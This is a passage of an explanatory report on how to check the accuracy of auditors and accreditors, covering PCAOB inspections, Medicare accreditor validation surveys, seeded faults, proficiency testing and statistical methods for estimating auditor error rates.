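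### Auditors in the supply chain

Global brands often hire "social auditors" to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Social auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier, under a standard that forbids such conditions.

Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest social auditing companies conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results, and they adjusted for factors such as the year and the number of earlier audits. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, in areas such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety.

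| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team was all female rather than all male | about 5% more |
| The team was mixed rather than all male | 7% more |
| Somebody on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
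| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Teams also reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked for the company, but each extra year added fewer. Auditors may learn where to look in their first years and later become more willing to overlook minor breaches.

These effects are modest. It takes about seven more training courses to add one violation to the average report. The study counts only reported violations, and nobody back-checked the factories, so a longer list could mean a better inspection or a fussier inspector. But the auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely that the best-trained teams were sent to the worst factories. The effect of who paid is harder to establish because brands usually decided that, and not at random, though the auditing company's staff said that the factory's record had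 not influenced the decision.

An 8 per cent difference is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand usually decided which factories to have audited, even when the factory paid, so a factory had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but if it is true, a rule that changes only who pays could leave most of the problem in place.

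### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had more to lose from a damaged reputation than from losing any one client, so by the reputation argument it should have audited carefully. But Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. The partners who handled Enron could lose a great deal by quarrelling with it, while a scandal would hurt thousands of colleagues who had never worked on its accounts.

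As Enron came under investigation in late 2001, Andersen employees shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had almost no business left. Losing its reputation destroyed Andersen, but too late to protect Enron's investors.

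Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate passed unanimously, according to the SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards*. The Act created the PCAOB, restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients, and moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of its directors. Three former SEC chairmen had urged Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, Duflo and colleagues note, but it did not. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor now faces inspection. Brundage and colleagues want government-backed oversight for auditors of AI too, as do Farley and Lansang (2025) in *AI Auditing*.

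### How the PCAOB inspects a firm

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. In 2024 its inspectors reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). An inspection runs roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors choose which of the firm's audits to review. The firm should not know the choice in advance, which is why a leak of inspection plans to KPMG was so damaging.
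2. They read the auditor's files on selected parts of each audit, usually the most complex or risky ones.
3. They send the firm written comments on apparent faults, and the firm replies.
4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board.
5. The board approves a final report. The firm can ask the SEC to review disputed findings before publication.
6. The PCAOB publishes the report, but withholds criticisms of the firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

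The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the report, and the "deficiency rate" is the share of inspected audits with such a finding. A Part I.A finding means the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion it signed, whether or not the opinion was right. For example, PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a consumer goods company in which Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of certain prices used to record revenue. It also tested too small a sample of one business unit's revenue.

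Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, PCAOB inspectors do not repeat the measurement. They work from the auditor's files and the company's public statements, without direct access to its managers or books. They can catch an auditor who skipped a test, but may miss an error in the accounts if the auditor documented the work well.

Audit firms warn that readers will mistake every deficiency for a false set of accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the profession's association, notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The warning is fair, but inspectors who cannot see the company's books will not find every error that needs correcting.

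### The latest results

The PCAOB published its results for 2025 on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
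| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the first four firms in 2025, 27 at Grant Thornton and 29 at BDO. Across all inspected firms, including small ones, the PCAOB found a deficiency rate of 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66 per cent of the audits inspectors picked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

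These rates do not describe a typical audit, because inspectors deliberately choose riskier ones. In 2025 they chose 48 Deloitte audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked four more to study particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Over the three years to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 21 of the 138 Deloitte audits they chose for risk, or 15 per cent, but in only three of the other 45, or 7 per cent. The published rate probably overstates how often Deloitte's audits are deficient.

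Comparing years or firms is also risky. The PCAOB itself warns against it, because the mix of audits and topics changes.

A random sample would solve much of this problem, but 12 audits are too few. If one in ten of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include no deficient audits 28 per cent of the time. The PCAOB could publish the combined results of randomly selected audits from all large firms over several years to show whether ordinary audits are improving.

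### Has inspection improved audits?

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that pressure from inspections has substantially improved audits since 2002. The published deficiency rates cannot confirm this. The rate for the Big Four firms rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022, while inspections continued every year. Audits may have become worse, or inspectors may have become stricter.

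A better test compares auditors who face inspection with auditors who do not. Some foreign governments have kept PCAOB inspectors out, even though companies from those countries sell shares in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and reported weak financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The main objection is that countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

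Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But investors can be wrong about how good an audit is.

Both studies suggest a real benefit, but neither is as convincing as the Gujarat experiment, where the researchers randomly chose who faced back-checks and then measured the pollution themselves. Nobody has run a similar experiment on American financial audits by randomly varying inspections and re-auditing a sample of accounts.

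### An overseer under pressure

In 2025 the House voted to eliminate the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, and three other new members. George Botic, the previous acting chairman, stayed on as a member.

EY's deficiency rate fell more than any other Big Four firm's in the first results published under the new board. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer points out that the reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. He suggests that firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts, and asks whether Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant, also a former EY partner, stayed out of decisions about EY. He has no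 direct evidence that either intervened.

However, Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that Botic said in September 2025, four months before the new appointments, that early results showed fewer serious flaws at the six largest firms. At least part of the improvement therefore came before the change of leadership. But the size of the fall was not clear from his remarks, and the final reports still had to go through the new board.

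Logothetis now wants inspectors to concentrate on a firm's quality control system and review individual audits mainly to see whether that system works. He argues in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* that a limited set of audits gives an incomplete view of a firm. In September 2026 the PCAOB relaxed the quality control standard that the new inspections will rest on. Botic supported much of the change but objected to dropping a quality control function required of firms with more than 100 public-company clients, according to Accounting Today. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November.

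The board has also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Investors rely on audits but do not choose the auditor, so they have the most to lose if inspections become lenient.

A firm's quality control system can look sound on paper while its audits are poor. Gujarat required recertification, limited how long an auditor could serve a plant and set severe penalties for false reports, but its auditors still missed about two-thirds of excessive readings. This was discovered only when the measurements were repeated. If inspectors review fewer individual audits, they will have fewer chances to discover that a firm mostly doesn't follow its own procedures. Logothetis is right that inspectors learn little about a whole firm from a few risky audits, but choosing more of the audits at random would give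 them the wider view he wants and still test the work itself.

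## How can an auditor's accuracy be measured?

An auditor can make two kinds of mistake. Passing a faulty case is a miss, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 boilers, 50 of them faulty:

| | Faulty boilers | Sound boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports a fault | 40 | 19 (false alarms) |
| Inspector passes the boiler | 10 (misses) | 931 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

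The miss rate is the share of faulty boilers that the inspector passes, which here is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of sound boilers that the inspector rejects, which here is 19 out of 950, or 2 per cent.

An overseer needs both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because an inspector can avoid all misses by rejecting every boiler, or all false alarms by passing every boiler. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because this inspector judges 97 per cent of the boilers correctly, but somebody who passed all of them without looking would judge 95 per cent correctly. Although the inspector rejects only 2 per cent of sound boilers, nearly a third of the rejected boilers are sound, because sound boilers are much more common than defective ones.

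Filling in the table requires knowing which boilers are really faulty. Methods of checking auditors differ mainly in how they establish this, and some don't establish it at all.

### Reading, watching and repeating

The cheapest method is to read the auditor's files and look for skipped tests, as PCAOB inspectors do. This works even months later and does not disturb the auditee. But if the auditor never noticed a problem, the file won't show it. Auditors can also tidy their files before an inspection or record work they never did, as BF Borgers did.

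In a witnessed audit, an assessor accompanies the auditor and watches. The assessor may see things that would not be recorded in any file, such as the auditor accepting a manager's word without checking. A witnessed audit takes up the assessor's time for the whole visit, and auditors can easily game it by behaving better than usual, for example by inspecting a basement they normally skip.

Re-performance means repeating an auditor's work without seeing the auditor's results, as in the Gujarat back-checks. It can reveal both incompetence and dishonesty, but it may cost as much as the original audit. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of audit quality and make it public. An auditor who learns which cases the second team will repeat can take extra care over those. The auditee may also change between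 the visits, and the second team may make its own mistakes. Both problems have affected the American system for checking hospital accreditors.

### How Medicare checked its accreditors

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state inspection or by hiring a private accreditor. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approves the accreditors. The largest, the Joint Commission, covered about 83 per cent of accredited hospitals in 2021.

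Until March 2020, CMS tested the accreditors with validation surveys, which CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes:

1. The accreditor surveys a hospital.
2. Within 60 days, state inspectors carry out their own full survey without knowing what the accreditor found.
3. CMS lists the serious deficiencies that the state inspectors found, such as inadequate nursing or fire safety.
4. If the accreditor reported nothing comparable to one of them, CMS counts the whole survey as a miss, even if the accreditor found all the others.

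CMS then calculates a disparity rate:

disparity rate = surveys in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all validation surveys

The last full year of results was fiscal 2019. The final column follows from CMS's counts:

| Type of facility | Validation surveys | State found serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Share of deficient facilities missed |
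|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural ("critical access") hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors missed serious deficiencies at seven of the eight home health agencies where state inspectors found any, the same share as at hospitals. Yet their disparity rate for home health agencies was one-fifth of the rate for hospitals. The disparity rate is the share of facilities with serious deficiencies multiplied by the share of those facilities where the accreditor missed them, so it is lower when fewer facilities have serious deficiencies. Few home health agencies had any, mainly because they treat patients at home and so have no building that could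 fail inspection.

The pandemic stopped the surveys partway through fiscal 2020. By then state inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 19 of 40 hospitals, and accreditors had missed some of these deficiencies at 18 of the 19. The disparity rate was therefore 18 out of 40, or 45 per cent. CMS published this figure, the latest available, in August 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had warned about the disparity rate two decades earlier in *Medicare* (2004). In its hypothetical example, an accreditor that missed all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 would have a disparity rate of only 18 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which CMS could then act. A CMS official told GAO that CMS had no evidence for choosing 20 per cent and had picked a figure it thought Congress would accept. The Joint Commission exceeded the 20 per cent threshold three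 years running, but its special legal status at the time prevented CMS from acting.

In 2015 CMS replaced the 20 per cent trigger for reviewing hospital accreditors with a general review of their performance (Federal Register, 2015). Under the regulation in force in June 2026, CMS must still analyse the disparity rate, but no particular rate obliges it to act (eCFR, *Ongoing review of accrediting organizations*). Accreditors of medical laboratories still face a review at 20 per cent, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules.

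### Were the comparisons fair?

Many commenters on CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) objected that a hospital may have changed between the two surveys. They also disliked putting hospitals through two full inspections within 60 days.

The objection about timing is partly right, because repairs made before the state inspection inflate the miss rate. Suppose 100 hospitals have serious deficiencies. The accreditor reports 50 of them, and 40 of those 50 fix everything before the state inspectors arrive. The inspectors then find 60 deficient hospitals, of which the accreditor missed 50. The measured miss rate is 83 per cent (50 of 60), but the true rate is 50 per cent. The Joint Commission raised this objection to GAO's finding that it had missed 123 of 157 deficient hospitals, and the last column of the table has the same bias. The disparity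 rate does not, because prompt repairs change neither the number of missed hospitals nor the number of surveys.

New deficiencies can also appear between the visits. CMS tried to allow for this by counting only deficiencies that had probably existed at the first survey. Many building defects take longer than 60 days to develop. In fiscal 2019, the Joint Commission missed serious problems with the physical environment, which includes fire safety, in 23 per cent of its 88 validation surveys.

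The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* says that small samples may lead to higher disparity rates. CMS says the same and gives the example of 12 misses in 77 surveys, or 16 per cent, compared with 12 misses in 38, or 32 per cent. This is a mistake, because halving the number of surveys should also roughly halve the number of misses. Small samples make the rate less certain in both directions. The accreditor DNV had six misses in nine hospital surveys in fiscal 2020, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent.

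A better objection is that state inspectors also make mistakes. GAO reports that between 2000 and 2002, inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 per cent of their validation surveys. Inspectors in Florida and New York found them in less than 10 per cent, and those in Louisiana found none. Hospitals are unlikely to differ that much between states. An older federal review, *Hospital Quality*, also criticised the surveys because the state inspectors and the Joint Commission used different standards.

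### From repeating surveys to watching them

CMS largely accepted the objections. Under the rule it published in June 2026, which takes effect a year later, it will stop repeating surveys and send observers to accompany the accreditor's team. They will count how many of Medicare's conditions the team examines, to give a process disparity rate:

process disparity rate = (conditions due for examination − conditions examined) ÷ conditions due for examination

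A team that examines 75 of 100 conditions has a rate of 25 per cent. An accreditor that does not meet a threshold set by CMS will have to submit a plan of correction, which CMS will publish.

Observing survey teams can show why surveys go wrong. In a pilot in 2018 and 2019, observers saw teams stick to a strict timetable whatever they found, tick yes-or-no boxes without investigating further, and apparently accept a facility's word as proof. The process disparity rate averaged 10 per cent in the pilot's 11 hospital surveys, while repeat surveys at the time gave a disparity rate of 42 per cent. A gap is to be expected, because the two rates measure different things and a team that examines every condition can still overlook a deficiency. CMS also warns against reading much into so few surveys.

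Surveyors may also work harder when observed, as GAO found with nursing home inspectors. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their strongest teams, but it rarely saw the same surveyors twice in the later pilot. This does not show how hard those surveyors would have worked unobserved. The rule requires unannounced observations, but CMS gave accreditors notice during the pilot and says it may have to enforce the requirement flexibly because the visits are hard to schedule.

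In 2024 CMS had proposed using both methods. Even a small random sample of repeat surveys would have kept a routine check on what accreditors miss.

### Seeded faults and covert tests

An overseer can test an auditor by planting a fault, because it then knows the right answer in advance. It can send a laboratory a toy containing a measured dose of lead, or add a false invoice to a set of accounts. In a covert test, it may invent the entire organisation being audited. In 2010, congressional investigators submitted 20 bogus products from made-up companies to Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient goods. The programme certified 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, and rejected two.

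Such tests show whether an auditor finds the faults in ordinary work, when nobody seems to be watching. The main work is making the planted faults realistic and safe, and then removing them. Auditors can game these tests, like the secret tests in Rahman's contract, if somebody tips them off or if the faults look artificial. The overseer should also include sound cases, or an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting a fault every time.

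The number of faults matters too. If an auditor misses a share *m* of faults, the chance of finding all of *n* seeded faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The chance that the overseer sees at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

| True miss rate | Seeded faults needed for a 95% chance of seeing a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A perfect score on a short test is therefore weak evidence that an auditor is accurate. An auditor who misses about 5 per cent of faults would still find all 59 faults in a test about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who finds all *n* faults in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*.

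Measuring an auditor's miss rate takes many more faults than catching a single miss. The overseer needs about 246 faults to estimate a miss rate of around 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points. It needs about 200 faults per auditor to have an 80 per cent chance of telling apart one who misses 10 per cent and one who misses 20 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, with sound cases in place of faults.

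These figures assume that each fault is a separate test of the auditor. They don't apply to fourteen faults in one basement, because an auditor who skips the basement misses all of them.

Seeding still needs far fewer cases than re-performance when real faults are rare. If 5 per cent of boilers are faulty, a second team has to reinspect about 1,180 boilers to find 59 faulty ones. But overseers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

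### Proficiency testing

Laboratories regularly take a test in which many of them measure the same material. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the organisers of these tests, and another, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. A typical round works like this:

1. The organiser prepares a batch of material, such as powdered paint containing lead, and checks that it is uniform.
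2. Each laboratory receives a portion, measures it and reports the result.
3. The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, its best estimate of the true amount.
4. Each laboratory receives a score, usually a z-score.

The formula is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable among competent laboratories. A score from −2 to 2 is acceptable. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is an action signal, meaning that the laboratory should find the cause and correct it.

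Suppose the assigned value is 90 milligrams of lead per kilogram and *σ* is 6:

| Laboratory | Result (mg/kg) | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 0.5 | Acceptable |
| B | 76 | −2.3 | Warning |
| C | 112 | 3.7 | Action |

Laboratory B may just have been unlucky. If a competent laboratory's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, it will score beyond 2 in about one round in 22, but beyond 3 in only about one in 370. Many schemes therefore treat warnings as an action signal only when there are two in a row.

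The assigned value can come from a known amount of lead, from a reference laboratory or from the average of the participants' results. The average is cheap, but it hides errors that most participants share. Suppose the paint contains 90 mg/kg, but most laboratories use a method that extracts only 80 per cent of the lead. Their average is 72, so they all get good scores. A laboratory that correctly reports 90 gets a z-score of 3 and is required to investigate its result as an error.

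Proficiency tests cost little per laboratory and allow direct comparisons among hundreds of them. But laboratories usually know which sample is the test, so they can give it to their best analyst, measure it several times or ask another laboratory what it found. American law forbids clinical laboratories to send these samples elsewhere for analysis, but disguising the sample as an ordinary customer's is a more reliable safeguard. Proficiency testing works best for things that an organiser can send to many participants, such as samples or a set of accounts, and less well for factories, which cannot be sent.

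### Waiting for something to go wrong

Accidents, bankruptcies and recalls expose some of the problems auditors miss without anyone having to set up a test, and they reflect the harm that audits are meant to prevent. But they are often too rare to distinguish a good auditor from a bad one. In the earlier example of 50 faulty boilers, if each missed fault had a one in 50 chance of causing an accident, the inspector who missed ten would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no accidents. An inspector who passed all 50 without looking would still have a 36 per cent chance.

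Accident records also provide almost no evidence about false alarms. A boiler that fails inspection does not run, so nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. Auditors can improve their records by choosing safer clients, and auditees can conceal accidents. Accident records are more useful when an overseer can pool thousands of audits or needs to decide whose work to repeat.

### When nobody knows the truth

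An overseer can also have two auditors examine the same cases separately and compare their reports. This requires a second audit, and the auditors can defeat the check by conferring. At least one auditor is wrong wherever the reports disagree, but both may be wrong even where they agree. Some agreement is also due to chance. For example, two inspectors who each pass 95 per cent of boilers at random will agree on about 90.5 per cent of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

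Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by its maximum possible value. If the inspectors agree about 92 per cent of boilers, and would agree about 90.5 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, so 92 per cent is only slightly better than chance here.

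In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two sets of reports can reveal each auditor's error rates even if nobody knows the truth about any case. The trick is to use two populations in which faults are not equally common. Suppose Mara and Nils each inspect the same 1,000 sites in the north and the same 1,000 in the south:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a fault | 291 | 148 |
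| Only Mara reports a fault | 59 | 52 |
| Only Nils reports a fault | 129 | 112 |
| Neither reports a fault | 521 | 688 |

Each column adds up to 1,000, so three of its numbers determine the fourth. The two regions therefore give six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: the share of faulty sites in each region, and each auditor's miss rate and false alarm rate.

Let *p* be the share of faulty sites in the north and *q* the share in the south. Define an auditor's skill as 1 minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate, so that a perfect auditor scores 1 and a coin-tosser 0. The unknowns then follow in five steps:

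1. Mara reports faults at 35 per cent of northern sites and 20 per cent of southern ones. The gap, 0.15, equals (*p* − *q*) times her skill. Nils reports 42 and 26 per cent, so 0.16 equals (*p* − *q*) times his skill.
2. If their reports were unrelated, both would report a fault at 0.35 × 0.42, or 14.7 per cent, of northern sites. They actually do so at 29.1 per cent. The excess, 0.144, equals *p*(1 − *p*) times both skills. The excess in the south, 0.096, equals *q*(1 − *q*) times both skills.
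3. Dividing each excess by the product of the two gaps, 0.024, removes the skills. This leaves *p*(1 − *p*) = 6(*p* − *q*)² and *q*(1 − *q*) = 4(*p* − *q*)².
4. The solution is *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.2. (The equations also allow *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8, but then both auditors would do worse than a coin-tosser.)
5. Mara's skill is therefore 0.15/0.2, or 0.75, and Nils's is 0.8. Working back from their southern reports, Mara misses 20 per cent of faults and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Both of Nils's rates are 10 per cent.

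The calculation works only if each auditor has the same error rates in both regions and the auditors' errors are independent, meaning that Nils is no more likely to miss a fault because Mara missed it.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for larger groups in 1979, using the example of anaesthetists who judged whether patients were fit for surgery. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority view of each case. It then estimates each person's error rates against that guess, revises the guess by giving more weight to the more reliable people, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

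The result can differ from the majority's verdict. Suppose 20 per cent of sites are faulty. One auditor, with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, reports a fault. Two others, each with a miss rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, report none. By Bayes' rule, the site has an 86 per cent chance of being faulty. This method, too, assumes that the auditors' errors are independent.

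### When auditors share a blind spot

Now suppose that Mara and Nils both learned to inspect from a checklist that omits one kind of fault. Fifty per cent of northern sites and 25 per cent of southern ones are faulty, but a fifth of the faulty sites have only the omitted kind. Mara and Nils treat these sites as they would sound ones, so their reports produce the same table as before. The calculation again gives miss rates of 20 per cent for Mara and 10 per cent for Nils, but the true rates are 35 and 26 per cent.

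The table doesn't reveal the error because all six numbers are used to find the six unknowns, which leaves none to test whether the auditors' errors are independent. Extra auditors with the same checklist would not help, because they would treat the same sites as sound. If somebody with a better method joined them and reported the hidden faults, Dawid and Skene's method could count those reports as false alarms. Automated graders that run on similar AI models can also miss the same faults.

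An overseer who suspects that the checklist omits a certain kind of fault can plant a few faults of that kind. Mara and Nils would miss nearly all of them, so even five would almost certainly reveal the omission. But somebody has to think of that kind of fault first, which is a good reason to have at least one auditor who uses a different method.

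## When should an auditor be re-examined?

Measuring an auditor's accuracy costs money, so most overseers wait for something to prompt a closer look. These triggers fall into five groups:

1. A fixed term runs out. Environmental auditors in Gujarat had to renew their certification every two years. Renewal can expose a bad auditor before anyone comes to harm, but only if it tests the auditor's actual work.
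2. An event raises doubts, such as an accident, a complaint, a whistleblower's report, a sale of the firm or the loss of key staff. Before 2007, Medicare reviewed organ transplant centres after complaints or when the centres themselves reported changes, according to CMS (2007). An accident comes too late for its victims, but a whistleblower or a change of staff can give early warning.
3. A performance figure passes a limit. Accreditors of American medical laboratories, for example, face a review when their disparity rate reaches 20 per cent. A figure based on seeded faults or repeat inspections can come before any harm. A figure based on deaths cannot.
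4. Misconduct or a conflict of interest comes to light. The regulator in Gujarat could disqualify an auditor for false reports. An overseer can spot a conflict of interest before the auditor has signed anything, whereas forgeries often surface years later.
5. The thing audited changes, or the requirements for it do. When CMS changes Medicare's conditions for hospitals, its regulations require it to compare each accreditor's standards with the new ones. This trigger can catch honest and competent auditors whose methods have become outdated, before the gap harms anyone.

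Fixed terms can leave a bad auditor in place for a long time. Suppose reviews take place every four years and catch a bad auditor half the time. An auditor that turns bad will keep its approval for six years on average, two until the next review and another four because reviews can miss the problem. Yearly reviews of the same quality would cut this to 18 months.

### How much evidence is enough?

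An overseer who withdraws approval may be punishing a good auditor, and one who does nothing may be keeping a bad one. Let *P* be the probability that the auditor is bad, *Cw* the cost of acting against a good auditor and *Ck* the cost of keeping a bad one. Acting costs (1 − *P*) × *Cw* on average, and doing nothing costs *P* × *Ck*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*P* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Ck*)

Suppose that one auditor in ten is bad. Bad auditors miss 40 per cent of faults and good ones miss 10 per cent. An overseer plants ten faults, and the auditor misses three. A bad auditor has a 21.5 per cent chance of missing exactly three, and a good one has a 5.74 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule,

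*P* = (0.1 × 0.215) / (0.1 × 0.215 + 0.9 × 0.0574) = 0.29

If wrongly withdrawing approval does 100 units of harm and keeping a bad auditor does 400, the overseer should withdraw approval when the probability that the auditor is bad exceeds 100/500, or 20 per cent, even if the auditor is probably good.

This seems harsh because the overseer had only two choices. Suppose it can also open a review that costs 5 and always reveals whether the auditor is bad. A bad auditor would still do 40 of harm before the review ends.

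| Response | Average cost | Cost when *P* is 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 400*P* | 118 |
| Withdraw approval now | 100(1 − *P*) | 71 |
| Review first | 5 + 40*P* | 17 |

A review is the response with the lowest expected loss whenever *P* is between 1.4 and 68 per cent. Opening a review takes far less evidence than withdrawing approval because a mistaken review causes a loss of 5, compared with 100 for a mistaken withdrawal.

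| Faults missed out of ten | Probability that the auditor is bad | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | Do nothing |
| 1 | 1% | Do nothing |
| 2 | 6% | Review |
| 3 | 29% | Review |
| 4 | 71% | Withdraw |
| 5 | 94% | Withdraw |

Slow reviews strengthen the case for acting at once. If a bad auditor could do 200 units of harm before the review ended, the overseer's threshold for withdrawing approval should be 32 per cent instead of 68.

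The result also depends on the share of auditors who are bad, which overseers rarely know. If one in 50 were bad, an auditor who missed three faults would have a 7 per cent chance of being bad. If one in three were bad, the chance would be 65 per cent. Overseers could estimate the share by back-checking a random sample of auditors.

### How Medicare flagged transplant centres

American transplant centres show what can happen when a regulator ties approval to a number. They are hospitals, not auditors, but Medicare faced the same question of when a poor record should put an approval at risk. CMS's *Solid Transplant Programs* (2016) describes how the rule worked:

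1. Every six months, a national registry counted how many of a centre's patients had died or lost their new organ within a year of the transplant. Each report covered two and a half years.
2. The registry calculated how many such failures to expect, given the health of the patients and donors and the condition of the organs.
3. CMS flagged the centre if the actual number was more than 150 per cent of the expected number, exceeded it by more than three, and was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.05).
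4. One flag called for improvement. A second within two and a half years put the centre's Medicare approval at risk.

A transplant centre that lost its Medicare contract might have to close. Few did, but the threat changed how centres behaved, according to the medical literature that Akin and Heumann summarise in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*. Survival rates rose, particularly at the weakest centres, but centres also took the sickest patients off their waiting lists and turned down riskier kidneys.

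Transplant centres were tempted to turn away sicker patients because doing so raised their survival rates. Suppose a centre has 80 patients who each have a 98 per cent chance of surviving the year after a transplant, and 20 sicker patients who each have an 80 per cent chance. If it operates on all of them, its expected survival rate is 94.4 per cent. If it turns away the 20 sicker patients, the rate rises to 98 per cent without any improvement in care. Chan and Roth (2024), in *Regulation of Organ Transplantation and Procurement*, point out that regulators measured only the transplants a centre performed and ignored what happened to the patients it declined. Those patients could usually stay on dialysis, but people tend to live longer with a new kidney.

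The rule also became stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it, because it compared each centre with the national average, which improved. In 2007 an average kidney centre could lose up to 10.7 transplanted kidneys per 100 within a year and still comply, but by 2014 it could lose only 7.9. Meanwhile, the number of adult kidneys that surgeons recovered from dead donors but never transplanted rose from 2,632 in 2007 to 3,159 in 2015. CMS suspected that centres were avoiding kidneys that might hurt their records, although the counts alone cannot prove it.

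In May 2016 CMS raised the threshold that put a centre's approval at risk to 185 per cent of the expected number of deaths or graft failures. In September 2019 it stopped requiring good outcomes for re-approval. Transplant surgeons, whose centres the rule had threatened, applauded the change in ASTS's *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019). Akin and Heumann add that the reviews had been expensive and had given centres little useful advice.

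### Repeated looks and false alarms

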